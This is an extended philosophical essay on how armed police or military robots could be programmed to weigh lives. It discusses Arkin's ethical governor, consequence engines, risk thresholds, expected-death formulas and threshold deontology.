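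Another objection is that the passengers' deaths are not really a means, because the air force needs to destroy the plane and would succeed just as well if the seats were empty. Under the doctrine of double effect, the deaths look more like a side effect, although a nearly certain one. The judges' conclusion therefore seems to need a broader rule than a ban on using people, such as a ban on any action that the state knows will kill innocent people. Even that ban would not clearly forbid a shot with a 10% chance of killing a bystander.

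Lepsius also observed that the judgment denied parliament the right to make tragic choices. Anyone who shoots down a plane must act without the law's permission. The judges expressly left open how criminal law would treat such a person, so a minister could still give the order and face the consequences. But if a robot's makers want it to break the rule in an extreme case, they have to write the exception into its software beforehand, which is the kind of authorisation the judges refused to allow.

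### Turning a prohibition into code

The best-known early attempt to make a machine obey such prohibitions was a prototype "ethical governor" for armed drones, which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues described in 2009. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that people generally credit Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

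The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It checks each proposal in five steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a hospital". A target counts as identified only if the system's confidence passes a set level.
2. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders. A single breach blocks the attack.
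3. If there is no breach, it looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to destroy enemy convoys. Without one, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches for the weapon and release point that would probably destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. If even the best option would do more harm than the target's importance allows, it blocks the attack.
5. It either lets the weapon fire or reports which rule stood in the way, so that the robot or its operator can make another plan.

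Arkin's group tested the governor in simulation. When a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because it classed the cemetery as protected cultural property. In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. An absolute prohibition protected the hospital, whereas the people in the taxi counted only as expected harm for the governor to minimise. To protect bystanders in a square as strictly as the hospital, a programmer would have to prohibit firing when it puts one of them in danger, and decide what level of danger triggers the prohibition.

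Nallur (2020) explains in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that engineers like constraints of this kind because a program that satisfies them is mathematically certain never to reach a forbidden state. But the guarantee covers only what the software has recorded, so if the robot's camera mistakes a crouching child for a rucksack, the governor can approve a shot through the child without breaking any constraints.

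Arkin's group acknowledged assuming that targets would be identified accurately. Dennis and Fisher point out that the group's test scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that even people find it very hard to tell soldiers from civilians when fighters wear no uniform. Police face the same problem, since gunmen in public squares seldom dress differently from anyone else. Nallur also argues that no known governor could judge whether a response is proportionate. Arkin's did produce an answer, but it relied on weapon statistics and harm limits that his group had made up for the demonstration.

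Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers in his position get "little or no feedback" from the Defense Department after handing in a project. The governor has had more visible successors outside the military. Arkin and a colleague adapted it to watch conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers, and to step in if, for example, someone raises their voice. Researchers in Bristol built "consequence engines", which simulate the results of possible actions so that a robot can move to protect someone as well as avoid causing harm. Dennis and others verified mathematically that a program controlling an unmanned aircraft would violate an ethical principle only if every other option was worse.

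In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) tested nine rules on a robot that helps diabetic patients exercise and keep to a diet. Each rule has a default and may have exceptions that begin with "unless". For example, if a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute, unless the patient has been hurt, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Checking the rules added almost no delay. A police drafter could use the same format and write an absolute prohibition as a rule with no "unless".

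A governor can also learn from examples what is dangerous. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) trained a small language model to judge written descriptions of actions and to stop a simulated robot arm when the risk score was too high. The model classified about 73% of descriptions correctly, but it missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, or about a third. Larger models would probably do better, but a governor of this kind would still fail to enforce its rule whenever its classifier missed a breach.

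### The problem of risk

The governor's confidence level raises a difficulty for absolute prohibitions generally: how likely must it be that an act is of the forbidden kind before the prohibition applies? Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrated this with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting him is the only way to save them, but nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. They assumed that an absolutist would forbid killing him if he was not doing it on purpose. Many absolutists would disagree, as Huemer notes, but the question about uncertainty remains.

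Huemer sets out three possible answers. One is that any chance at all is enough. A robot under this rule could never fire, since there is always some chance that it has the wrong person. The rule would probably also forbid police to drive to the scene, because they might run someone over.

The opposite answer is that the prohibition applies only when the forbidden result is certain. Hardly anything is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply. It would not rule out shooting a man who was 99% likely to be innocent, if enough lives were at stake.

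The remaining option is a limit on risk, such as a rule that the robot may not take a shot with more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person. This forbids the shot in the square, where the chance is about 14%. Now suppose that ten gunmen appear on ten different days, each in a square where nobody else is in the line of fire. The only risk is the 4% chance that the man the robot shoots is innocent, so the rule permits every shot. Yet the chance that at least one of the ten shots kills an innocent man is 34% (1 − 0.96¹⁰). If a risk above 5% is too much for one shot, it seems strange to allow a series of shots with a 34% risk.

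A stricter limit on the risk per shot only postpones the problem. If the risk is 0.1%, there is a 63% chance of at least one such death over a thousand shots. Huemer makes the same point about criminal courts, which are practically certain to punish some innocent people over millions of trials, however careful each jury is.

The limit could cover all of a robot's shots together. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises ethical governors for judging individual actions or short plans, and proposes a running total of how far a machine's behaviour has strayed from what is acceptable. Such a total could help inspectors decide when to withdraw a robot, but it works badly as a rule for individual shots. A robot that had used up its allowance would have to let the next gunman kill, while an identical robot beside it with some allowance left could fire. If all robots shared one allowance, the people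 in a square might go unprotected because robots in another city had used it up.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that moral constraints protect each person separately, not the group as a whole. Each of the ten men faces a 4% risk. Nobody faces the total risk of 34%, so nobody has a complaint about it.

A limit on each person's risk fits the idea that people have separate lives, but in a crowd it can allow many deaths. If a weapon would stop the gunman but was certain to kill ten of the 500 people in the square at random, each person would face a 2% risk, so a 5% limit per person would allow its use. Huemer gives a similar example from war, in which a limit on each person's risk favours destroying one of ten cities at random over shooting a single man who is slightly too likely to be a civilian. The rule therefore also needs a limit on the total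 number of deaths expected from a shot.

In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith (2025) explores a rule that puts lives before any number of headaches but lets people disregard tiny risks of death, so that someone may still drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. He also shows that such a rule can give different answers depending on how someone lists the outcomes. Suppose ten of ten million pills are poisoned, and people may ignore any risk below one in five million. The chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is one in ten million, which is small enough to ignore, but the chance of picking one of the ten is one in a million, which is not.

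The square has the same problem. A bystander's average chance of being killed is one in 5,000, which engineers might treat as negligible, but the chance that some bystander dies is about one in ten. Smith proposes ignoring risks whose outcomes would be abnormal, rather than those that are improbable. This would probably not let the robot's makers ignore stray bullets, since it would not be abnormal for one to hit someone in a crowd.

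**Relying on double effect.** If the prohibition covers only intended deaths, the robot's makers can leave stray bullets out of the calculation. That leaves only the 4% risk of a wrong target in the square, so a 5% limit permits the shot. But Huemer points out that the doctrine does not settle how probable a target's innocence must be before killing him intentionally is prohibited. The makers therefore still need a limit, and ten such shots carry a 34% risk that at least one target is innocent.

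**Giving up absoluteness.** Huemer would treat killing an innocent person as a very serious wrong, but not an infinite one. A 4% chance of it would then count for 4% as much as a certainty. *In Dubious Battle* also rejects thresholds for killing under uncertainty and favours a broader theory of decision-making. Someone who gives the wrong a finite weight can still think that killing is much worse than letting die, but can no longer call the prohibition absolute.

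Military engineers have often aimed for less than an absolute rule. In a report for the US Navy, *Autonomous Military Robotics*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) agreed with Arkin that the goal should be a robot that behaves better than human soldiers, not one that never errs. That standard allows some wrongful killings, provided there are fewer than human soldiers would commit. An absolutist can reply that a lower total does not justify a wrongful killing to the person killed.

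### Drafting the prohibitions

A drafter who wanted to keep a prohibition absolute could apply it to where the robot directs force, which its makers control, and put numerical limits on the risks they cannot remove:

The robot may direct lethal force only at a person it has identified as an attacker under the threshold clause. It must never direct force at anyone else to reach, frighten or bargain with an attacker, whatever the benefit.

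The robot must hold fire if the chance that its target is innocent, or the expected number of bystander deaths from the shot, exceeds the legal limit. Police must record both figures for every shot and publish the totals.

The first paragraph forbids shooting through a hostage or killing a bystander on a gunman's orders, but it permits the shot in the square. The second paragraph permits that shot only if the limits are at least 5% for mistaken identity and 0.1 for bystander deaths. A legislature that lowered the limit for mistaken identity to 1% would forbid the shot, even though firing would probably have saved lives.

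The published totals would show how many wrongful deaths the police had expected from their robots, and inspectors could compare them with the number that occurred. But the totals would not stop an individual shot. The clause also leaves a gap because it specifies only when the robot must hold fire and never requires it to shoot, even when three people will probably die if it does not.

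## Writing a rule that weighs lives

A weighing rule fills the gap in the draft prohibitions, because it can require the robot to shoot. In its simplest form it needs only one sentence:

The robot must take whichever available action has the lowest expected number of innocent deaths.

As before, an innocent person is anyone who poses no threat to anyone's life. The rule forbids no act in itself.

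### Counting the expected deaths

In the square, the answer depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the man is the attacker (0.95)
- *D*, the number of people who will die if he is the attacker and nobody stops him (3)
- *s*, the chance that the shot kills him (0.8)
- *b*, the expected number of bystander deaths from the shot (0.1)

If the robot holds fire, people die only if the man is the attacker, so the expected number of deaths is *pD*, or 0.95 × 3 = 2.85.

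If the robot fires, innocent people can still die in three ways:

- The man is innocent and the shot kills him: (1 − *p*)*s* = 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.
- The shot kills bystanders: *b* = 0.1.
- The man is the attacker, the shot fails and he goes on killing: *p*(1 − *s*)*D* = 0.95 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.57.

These add up to 0.71, so firing saves 2.14 lives on average and the rule requires the robot to shoot. Most of the 0.71 comes from failing to stop the attacker, so an engineer who wanted only to lower the total would improve the robot's aim before its ability to tell attackers from other people. A deontologist would worry most about the 0.04.

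### How sure the robot must be

The two options are equally good when their expected deaths are equal:

*pD* = (1 − *p*)*s* + *b* + *p*(1 − *s*)*D*

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves *psD* = (1 − *p*)*s* + *b*. The left side is the number of victims the shot saves, and the right side is the number of innocent people it kills. Solving for *p* gives the break-even confidence:

*p* = (*s* + *b*) / (*s*(*D* + 1))

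With the numbers from the square, this is 0.9 / 3.2, or about 28%, so the rule would have the robot shoot a man who is more likely innocent than not. If robots fired in 100 such squares, each time with 30% confidence, and the 30% was accurate, they would save 72 people from attackers and kill 56 innocent suspects and 10 bystanders. The rule permits these shootings because the 72 people saved outnumber the 66 killed.

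The figure is so low because wrongly shooting kills one suspect, while wrongly holding fire lets three people die. Even with no danger to bystanders, the break-even confidence would be 1/(*D* + 1), which is below half whenever the attacker would kill more than one person.

So far the attacker's own death has cost nothing. A utilitarian would count it like any other, which raises the expected deaths from firing to 1.47 and the break-even confidence to (*s* + *b*)/(*sD*), or 37.5%. The choice matters most when few people are in danger:

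| Deaths if nobody stops the attacker | Break-even, innocent deaths only | Break-even, attacker's death counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | The robot never fires |
| 3 | 28% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |
| 30 | 3.6% | 3.8% |

If the rule counted every life equally, the robot would let a murderer kill his only victim, because shooting him would save no lives on balance and would endanger bystanders. Principle 9 of the UN's firearms rules lets an officer shoot to save that victim.

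Ignoring the attacker's death causes a different problem. Suppose the robot is certain it has identified the attacker, no bystander is at risk, and it can use either a bullet that works 80% of the time or a harmless stun device that works 79% of the time. Under the rule, the robot fires the bullet, which will probably kill him, to save an extra 0.03 lives. This violates the purpose of the necessity requirement, even if it meets the wording. A drafter could compromise by counting an attacker's death as half of an innocent person's. The robot would then choose the stun device in this case. To shoot in other cases, it would need to be 75% confident that it had the right person when protecting one victim, and 32% confident when protecting three.

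None of these weights changes the bottom row much. Under the rule, a robot should still shoot a man it suspects of carrying a bomb that would kill 30 people, even if he is about 95% likely to be harmless.

A consequentialist can fairly object that the robot rarely has just two options. Suppose again that the attacker kills one person every ten seconds, and that watching for ten seconds would settle whether the man is the attacker without improving the robot's aim. If the robot is 30% confident that he is, the expected deaths are 0.84 if it fires at once, 0.90 if it never fires, and only 0.45 if it watches first. Watching first is the best option whenever the robot's confidence is below about 53%, but at 95% it would double the expected deaths compared with firing at once. A well-drafted weighing rule would therefore let the robot look again, and a robot following it would shoot a probably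 innocent man less often than the 28% threshold implies. It would still shoot him if there were no time to look, as with the suspected bomber.

### A robot that simulates outcomes

The consequence engine from Bristol is a small working example of a weighing rule. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and his colleagues described it in 2014. Arkin's governor compares a proposed attack with a list of prohibitions, whereas the consequence engine compares the robot's options with one another. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, explain how it works:

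1. The engine intercepts the robot's normal choice of action and simulates every action available to it.
2. It scores the predicted outcome for each person and for the robot: 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole.
3. If people would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it carries on with its normal safe actions. Otherwise it takes the action with the least dangerous outcome for people.

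Winfield's group tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while others stood in for people heading for the hole. The robot normally avoided collisions, but because a fall scored worse (10) than a collision (4), it would drive towards one of these "people" to make them turn away. With one person in danger, it succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on noise, which person moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both.

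Dennis and colleagues then rebuilt the engine as a program whose behaviour they could check mathematically, on a simulated grid of 25 squares. They proved that a person never fell into the hole if the robot had a safe path to them and believed they were in danger. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

Their version first keeps the actions that are best for people and only then considers the robot, so no amount of damage to the machine can justify harm to a person. A police robot should have the same order of priority, since it has no life to defend. The scores are harder to transfer, because the program adds them up when several people are at risk, and three collisions (12) would then outweigh one fall (10). That hardly matters for toy robots, but in a police robot, whoever set the scores would be deciding how many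 injuries are as bad as one death.

### Where the numbers would come from

Shootings by human officers are an obvious source of figures for a real robot. One of the most relevant happened on a crowded New York pavement on the morning of 24 August 2012. Jeffrey Johnson shot dead a former colleague, Steve Ercolino, near the Empire State Building, then tucked his pistol under his arm and walked off among the commuters. Witnesses pointed him out to two officers, who followed him. When he turned and aimed at them, they killed him.

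Johnson never fired at the officers. Their shots wounded nine bystanders, three with bullets and six with fragments, though none of the wounds was life-threatening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Police officers’ gunfire wounded 9 near Empire State Building* (2012). One officer fired seven times and the other nine, and neither had fired on patrol before, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NYPD*. The NYPD's *Annual Firearms Discharge Report 2012* (2013) reports that those 16 rounds hit Johnson nine times.

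Applying the formula to this shooting shows which quantities are hard to estimate. The chance that Johnson was the killer was about as high as it ever gets, since witnesses had seen him do it and he was pointing a gun. But nobody knew how many more people he would kill, because he had a long-running dispute with Ercolino and had been walking past strangers without harming them. The officers had good reason to think he was about to kill one of them. If two robots had stopped him instead, he would have been aiming at machines, and *D* might have been close to zero.

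The rule would not require a very high *D*. If a robot is certain it has the right man, and *s* and *b* are as in the square, it fires once *D* exceeds *b*/*s*, or 0.125, which is equivalent to a one-in-eight chance of a single further murder. No test will reveal what a particular man intends to do next, though engineers can measure a robot's aim on a firing range.

The formula includes only deaths, so it leaves out the nine wounded bystanders. If a drafter counted each wound as a tenth of a death, the nine wounds would equal 0.9 deaths. Changing *b* from 0.1 to 0.9 would raise the break-even confidence in the square from 28% to 53%. To be consistent, the drafter would also have to count the people an attacker would wound, which would lower that figure again.

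Police hit rates vary widely. Kruzel (2018), in *Do more than 7 in 10 police bullets miss their mark*, found no national American figure. A study of New York from 1998 to 2006 by RAND, a research organisation, found that officers hit with 18% of their shots in gunfights and 30% when the suspect did not shoot back. The rate was 37% within seven yards. More recent figures are higher, at 44% in New York for most of 2017 and 48% in Los Angeles in 2016.

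The formula should use a hit rate per shooting rather than per bullet, since officers usually keep firing until the threat stops. The NYPD prefers to measure the share of shootings in which officers hit at least one suspect, which was 64% in 2012. In Dallas between 2003 and 2017, lone officers facing lone suspects hit the suspect in 54% of shootings, but with only 35% of their bullets, according to Pistol Wizard's *Police Shooting Stats*, which summarises Donner and Popovich's *Hitting (or missing) the mark* (2019).

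Not every hit kills, either. *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* covers 10,615 people whom American police shot and injured from 2015 to 2020. About 55% of them died. The proportion was 67% when there were signs of a mental or behavioural health problem and 52% when there were not. In New York in 2012, officers shot at 46 people and killed 16, or about 35%.

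If *s* were 0.35 instead of 0.8, the break-even confidence in the square would rise only from 28% to 32%, because a shot that is less likely to kill the attacker is also less likely to kill an innocent suspect. But the shot would save an average of only 0.88 lives instead of 2.14. Both figures understate the benefit of shooting, since many wounded attackers stop. They also understate the danger to bystanders, because an officer or robot that often misses will fire more bullets, which could hit people nearby.

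The data on bystanders are the most limited. In 2012, New York officers fired 331 rounds at people in 45 incidents and wounded ten bystanders, nine of them on one morning outside the Empire State Building. Without that morning, the average number wounded would have been a tenth as high. An estimate of *b* for crowds would depend on a few such days, and on shootings by officers with pistols rather than by robots.

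### Objections to adding up deaths

One objection to weighing lives is that a policy with fewer expected deaths can still be unjust to the people who bear the risk. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, take an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a one-in-500,000 risk of death, so 40 will probably die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but multiplies it by five for the remaining million, leaving 11. A weighing rule favours the second policy, yet the million could reasonably complain that they are endangered for everyone else's benefit. Nozick's point that people lead separate lives supports their complaint.

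The suspect in the square, if he is innocent, is in a similar position. If the robot fires, the average risk of death for people in the crowd falls from about one in 175 to one in 750, while the suspect's risk rises from zero to 80%.

A consequentialist can reply that nobody knows in advance who will be holding something dark when a firework goes off, so beforehand everyone who uses the square is safer with a robot that shoots at 95% confidence. This is a good reply if the mistakes are random. It is much weaker if the software tends to mistake the same kinds of people for attackers, such as builders carrying tools or off-duty officers with guns. They could tell in advance that the robot would make others safer by putting them at risk.

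Another objection is that the rule would let a robot use innocent people as means. In the earlier case of a gunman who will kill five hostages unless the robot shoots a bystander, the rule requires the robot to shoot. If the gunman in the square holds a hostage in front of him and the bullet would certainly kill her, firing still leads to fewer expected deaths (about 1.6) than holding fire (2.85).

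Consequentialists usually respond to the first case by arguing that giving in would encourage more such demands. That is probably true, but it makes the bystander's safety depend on a prediction. If the gunman's demand were secret and no one after him would ever think of making it, this argument would not protect her. Some consequentialists accept this, and reply that each of the five hostages also has only one life. They consider shooting through the hostage in the second case justified because it saves more people than it kills.

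A more practical complaint is that the formula makes guesses look precise. *On the challenges associated with the study of police use* notes that the United States has no national data on police shootings that people survive, and that local studies put the proportion of shootings that are fatal anywhere from 15% to 50%. A robot's estimate of 0.71 expected deaths, based on such figures, may look more scientific than it is.

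Rough figures can be good enough, because the robot only has to determine which option is better. In the square, with everything else unchanged, *D* could fall from 3 to 0.2, or *b* could rise from 0.1 to 2, and the rule would still favour firing. An officer also has to guess how many people a gunman will kill, and if a robot's guesses are recorded, others can check and correct them later. But the same tolerance for error means that the rule will favour shooting in almost any case where someone seems to have a gun in a crowd. The result is also open to manipulation, since an official who enters 30 for *D* instead of 3 cuts the confidence the robot needs from 28% to less than 4%.

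### Judging the policy instead of the shot

Many consequentialists would not give a robot the weighing rule. Rule consequentialists judge a rule by what would happen if people generally adopted it, and then judge acts by the best rule, even when breaking it would do more good. Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) is the best-known recent defence of this view. Someone who chose a robot's rule this way would have to count several bad effects that the formula for a single shot leaves out.

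The largest problem may be repeated error. Suppose robots across a country meet ten real attackers a year and a hundred innocent men who look just like them, and that the software rates every one of them 95% likely to be an attacker. If the robots always fire, they save 24 people, kill 80 innocent suspects and kill 11 bystanders, even though every shot is justified by the robots' own estimates. A legislature would have to know how badly real software would misjudge a crowd before it could predict the results of the policy.

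A government could also abuse the formula by describing a protest it disliked as a probable massacre and entering figures to match. Fear would do harm even without such abuse. People who knew that a machine overhead might shoot them at 28% confidence might stay away from demonstrations, and the formula would not count this as a loss because nobody had died.

Criminals would also adapt to the rule. Under a weighing rule, a gunman gains by threatening to harm hostages unless the robot does what he wants. If the prohibition is absolute, he can protect himself by keeping a single hostage in the line of fire. That shield would be less useful under the weighing rule, which in the square would make the robot shoot through one or even two hostages. A rule consequentialist would have to estimate which tactic would lead to more deaths.

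Weighing lives might lead to near-absolute rules: never aim at a bystander, never send an armed robot to a demonstration, and never fire below a very high confidence threshold. The same reasoning could support a complete ban on armed robots. These rules could be worded exactly like a deontologist's.

J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, called this kind of loyalty to rules "rule worship". If the point of a rule is to save lives, he thought, it makes no sense to follow it when breaking it would save more. The objection is weaker for robots than for people. A person can usually follow a rule but break it in a particular case, whereas a robot's makers choose one program for thousands of machines and situations, so the consequences follow from their choice of rule.

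David Lyons raised a subtler problem in the 1960s. If breaking a simple rule would sometimes do more good, then a rule with an exception for those cases would have better results. With enough exceptions, the best rule would require exactly what a case-by-case calculation would. The usual answer is that people cannot learn or reliably apply a rule with thousands of exceptions. A robot can, so this answer is much weaker for robots. The remaining reasons to keep the rule simple are that inspectors must be able to check it and that people in a square will trust it only if they can understand it.

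### Fair risk instead of fewer deaths

Arkin defends armed robots in war on consequentialist grounds, arguing that they are justified if using them would lead to fewer deaths than using human soldiers. Simpson and Müller also defend such robots, but they deny that a lower death toll is enough to justify them. They look for a justification that each person at risk could accept.

Simpson and Müller borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system has to be, given its value, its cost and who will suffer if it fails. Engineers might design a bridge to withstand a hundred years of ordinary weather but not a flood that comes once in three centuries. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether a drug is safe enough, because that depends on how many patients have them. Simpson and Müller argue that a robot could likewise kill a civilian by mistake and still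 be reliable enough to use, and that the death might be nobody's fault.

The risk to civilians must be lower than it would be with an entirely human force, and as low as technology allows. Simpson and Müller compare the robot to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam creates a new danger because it might burst, but the villagers are better off if they are less likely to drown than before. Replacing soldiers with robots removes the soldiers' risk but only reduces the civilians'. Simpson and Müller think this inequality is acceptable if no fairer arrangement is available.

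Their test can reject a policy that a weighing rule would approve. Suppose human officers kill 10 innocent suspects a year and fail to save 90 victims, whereas robots would kill 20 and fail to save 40. The robots would cut total deaths from 100 to 60. But if most of the 20 came from a recognisable group, such as men who carry tools to work, that group could be in more danger than before, and the robots would fail the test. If the mistakes were equally likely to happen to anyone, everyone would be safer and the robots would pass the first condition.

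The second condition is harder for an autonomous police robot to meet. If a remote operator would make fewer mistakes without letting more victims die, the police would have to use the operator, because they could achieve a lower risk with existing technology. Simpson and Müller were also writing about war, and they thought the most promising uses were in places where civilians rarely go or are easy to identify, such as combat between aircraft, underwater warfare and attacks on armoured vehicles, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. A busy square has none of these advantages, so their slogan, "Regulate; don't ban", does not settle whether police should be allowed to use such robots there.

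### What people expect a robot to do

Psychologists have tested whether people want robots to weigh lives. In 2015 Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues published two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a runaway train in a mine that was about to kill four miners. Either a human repair worker or a repair robot could switch it onto a side track, where it would kill one. Scheutz and Malle say they redesigned the trolley problem this way to compare directly what people expect of humans and of robots.

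Participants were more likely to expect the robot than the human to sacrifice one miner to save four, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They generally thought the human was permitted to divert the train, yet they blamed the human more for diverting it than for doing nothing. Later studies by the same researchers found a similar asymmetry in blame.

The difference in what people expect did not appear in every situation. In *AI in the Sky*, a later study by Malle and colleagues, a human drone pilot or a machine had to decide whether to launch a missile at terrorists when the strike would endanger a child. Among participants willing to judge the machines, more than 80% said the strike should go ahead, whether the pilot or the machine was deciding, but they blamed the two differently. *AI in the Sky* suggests that people more readily see a human pilot as part of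 a chain of command, which can help to justify what the pilot does.

These results give a police force some reason to expect anger if its robot holds fire while a gunman kills people. They are weaker evidence that the public would accept the weighing rule, because participants in the mine scenario knew exactly who would die, and the single miner was not a suspect whom the robot might have misidentified. Researchers could test this better by asking people whether a robot in the square should shoot a man who is 70% likely to be innocent, and then whether they would walk through a square where it might do so.

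## Combining prohibitions with weighing

The draft prohibitions never require the robot to save anyone, and the weighing rule would have it shoot through a hostage. Many philosophers reject both results and try to combine prohibitions with weighing. They may apply the prohibitions first and weigh only the options that remain, allow a stronger duty to override any weaker one, or lift a prohibition once enough lives are at stake.

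### Prohibitions first

The simplest way to combine prohibitions with weighing is to follow the prohibitions wherever they apply and judge everything else by its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes such a view, modelled on Nozick's side constraints. A robot following it would rule out the forbidden actions and take whichever remaining action had the fewest expected innocent deaths.

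Suppose the robot in the square could fire at the man, hold fire, or shoot his brother to frighten him into surrender. The prohibitions rule out shooting the brother. Firing at the man leads to fewer expected deaths than holding fire, so the robot must fire. Arkin's governor similarly checked its prohibitions before searching for the least harmful way to attack.

This arrangement fills the gap in the prohibitions without letting the robot sacrifice bystanders to save a larger number of people. But the prohibition comes first however many people die. If a man with a bomb that would kill a thousand people hid behind one hostage, the robot would have to hold its fire.

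Some philosophers accept that a prohibition should be kept even when this leads to disaster. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Elizabeth Anscombe thought that a truly moral person would not even consider breaking a moral rule to avert a disaster. Bernard Williams held that such horrors lie beyond morality, and that people facing them simply act. Only Kant's answer is much help to a programmer, because whatever the robot does when a thousand people are about to die will follow from something its makers wrote or left out.

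### Duties that can outweigh one another

The British philosopher W. D. Ross denied that any duty is absolute. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, helping people and not harming them. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. For example, someone on the way to meet a friend should stop to help the victims of a car crash, even though this means breaking a promise to the friend.

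Ross thought the duty not to harm people was generally stronger than the duty to help them, but he gave no formula for weighing one duty against the other. Two followers who both understand his theory might therefore agree that the robot should fire in the square but disagree about whether it should fire through a hostage.

Philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and computer scientist Michael Anderson tried to teach a program how experts make such comparisons. They argue in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Philosophy Now) that Ross's approach combines the strengths of both traditions and that each profession can have its own list of duties.

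Their program MedEthEx dealt with patients who refuse treatment. A nurse can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scored each option from −2 to +2 on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. An ethicist told it which option was right in a few sample cases, and it searched for a principle that fitted them all.

Four of the 18 possible cases were enough for the program to find a principle that covered the rest. The principle is that the nurse should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or sacrifice a large benefit.

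A legislature could read a principle like that and reject it, which is an advantage over software whose reasoning nobody can inspect. But police work would be much harder to fit into the method. A scale from −2 to +2 cannot distinguish three deaths from 200. And where ethicists disagree about a case, as they do about shooting through hostages, the program will learn the opinions of whoever supplied the examples.

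Ross's theory also leaves unclear what can override the duty not to kill, which a drafter would have to settle. If saving more people is enough, deontology may collapse into consequentialism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If only another duty can override it, the theory starts to look like a long list of rules and exceptions.

Ross's duties can still add an obligation that the weighing rule lacks. On one reading, overriding a duty creates an obligation to make amends, so a person who rightly breaks a promise still owes an apology. A police force that took this view would compensate the family of a bystander killed by its robot, even if the robot had been right to fire.

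### Threshold rules

Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, calls himself a "threshold deontologist". He thinks that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, but that a terrible enough alternative can justify them. He has compared the growing harm from obeying a prohibition to water rising behind a dam, which does not spill over until it reaches the top.

Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, describes the view before arguing against it in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). On this view, nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but doing so becomes permissible or even mandatory if it would save enough people.

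Defenders of thresholds seldom commit to a number. Nagel once gave 50 deaths as an illustration. Suppose a legislature chose 20, so that a robot could kill innocent people only if doing so would save at least 20 others for each person killed.

The words "for each one" make the threshold rise with the number of people killed. If the prohibition instead lapsed whenever at least 20 lives were at stake, only the weighing rule would apply, and the robot could kill 15 innocent people to save 21. Under a ratio of 20 to one, it would have to save 300 people to justify killing 15.

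A threshold can also vary with the seriousness of the wrong. A robot might be allowed to knock a bystander over and break her wrist to save one person's life, but not to kill her to save five.

### Who has lost the protection

A threshold for killing innocent people does not restrict force against an attacker who has lost his protection against being killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes such a person as "liable" to be killed. Some philosophers think a murderer forfeits his right to life when he attacks, while others think the right never covered someone in his position. On both views, a defender does not wrong him by killing him, and he has no right to fight back.

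Killing an innocent person needs a different justification, which philosophers call "lesser evil". She keeps her right not to be killed, but her death makes possible enough good to override that right. Because she still has the right, many people think the state owes compensation for her death. Some philosophers think she is also permitted to resist.

It may be proportionate to kill several members of a gang to save one victim, but killing one innocent person is proportionate only if it saves considerably more than one. Jeff McMahan argues in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that killing a bystander as a side effect of saving one potential victim is disproportionate, because death would be about as bad for the bystander as for the victim.

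Most people accept diverting a runaway trolley to save five people, even though doing so kills one as a side effect. By that standard, a threshold of 20 looks high for stray bullets. But the doctrine of double effect treats intended harm more strictly than side effects, so a drafter could set the threshold at five for stray bullets and at 20 or more for shots aimed through a hostage.

If the man in the square is innocent, he has the same claim to protection as the bystanders. A prankster who points a realistic toy gun at someone has a weaker claim, and some philosophers consider him liable because he chose to appear threatening.

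Philosophers disagree about whether an attacker who is not responsible for his actions is liable to be killed. On the account associated with Judith Jarvis Thomson, he is liable simply because he will otherwise violate someone's right not to be killed. McMahan and Michael Otsuka hold that only people who are morally responsible for a threat are liable, so in their view a psychotic gunman keeps the same rights as a bystander.

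Combined with a threshold of 20, that account would require even a robot that never missed to let the psychotic gunman kill 19 people. Some philosophers would still allow his victims to defend themselves, because they think people may give their own lives extra weight, but that reasoning doesn't extend to the robot, since it has no life of its own.

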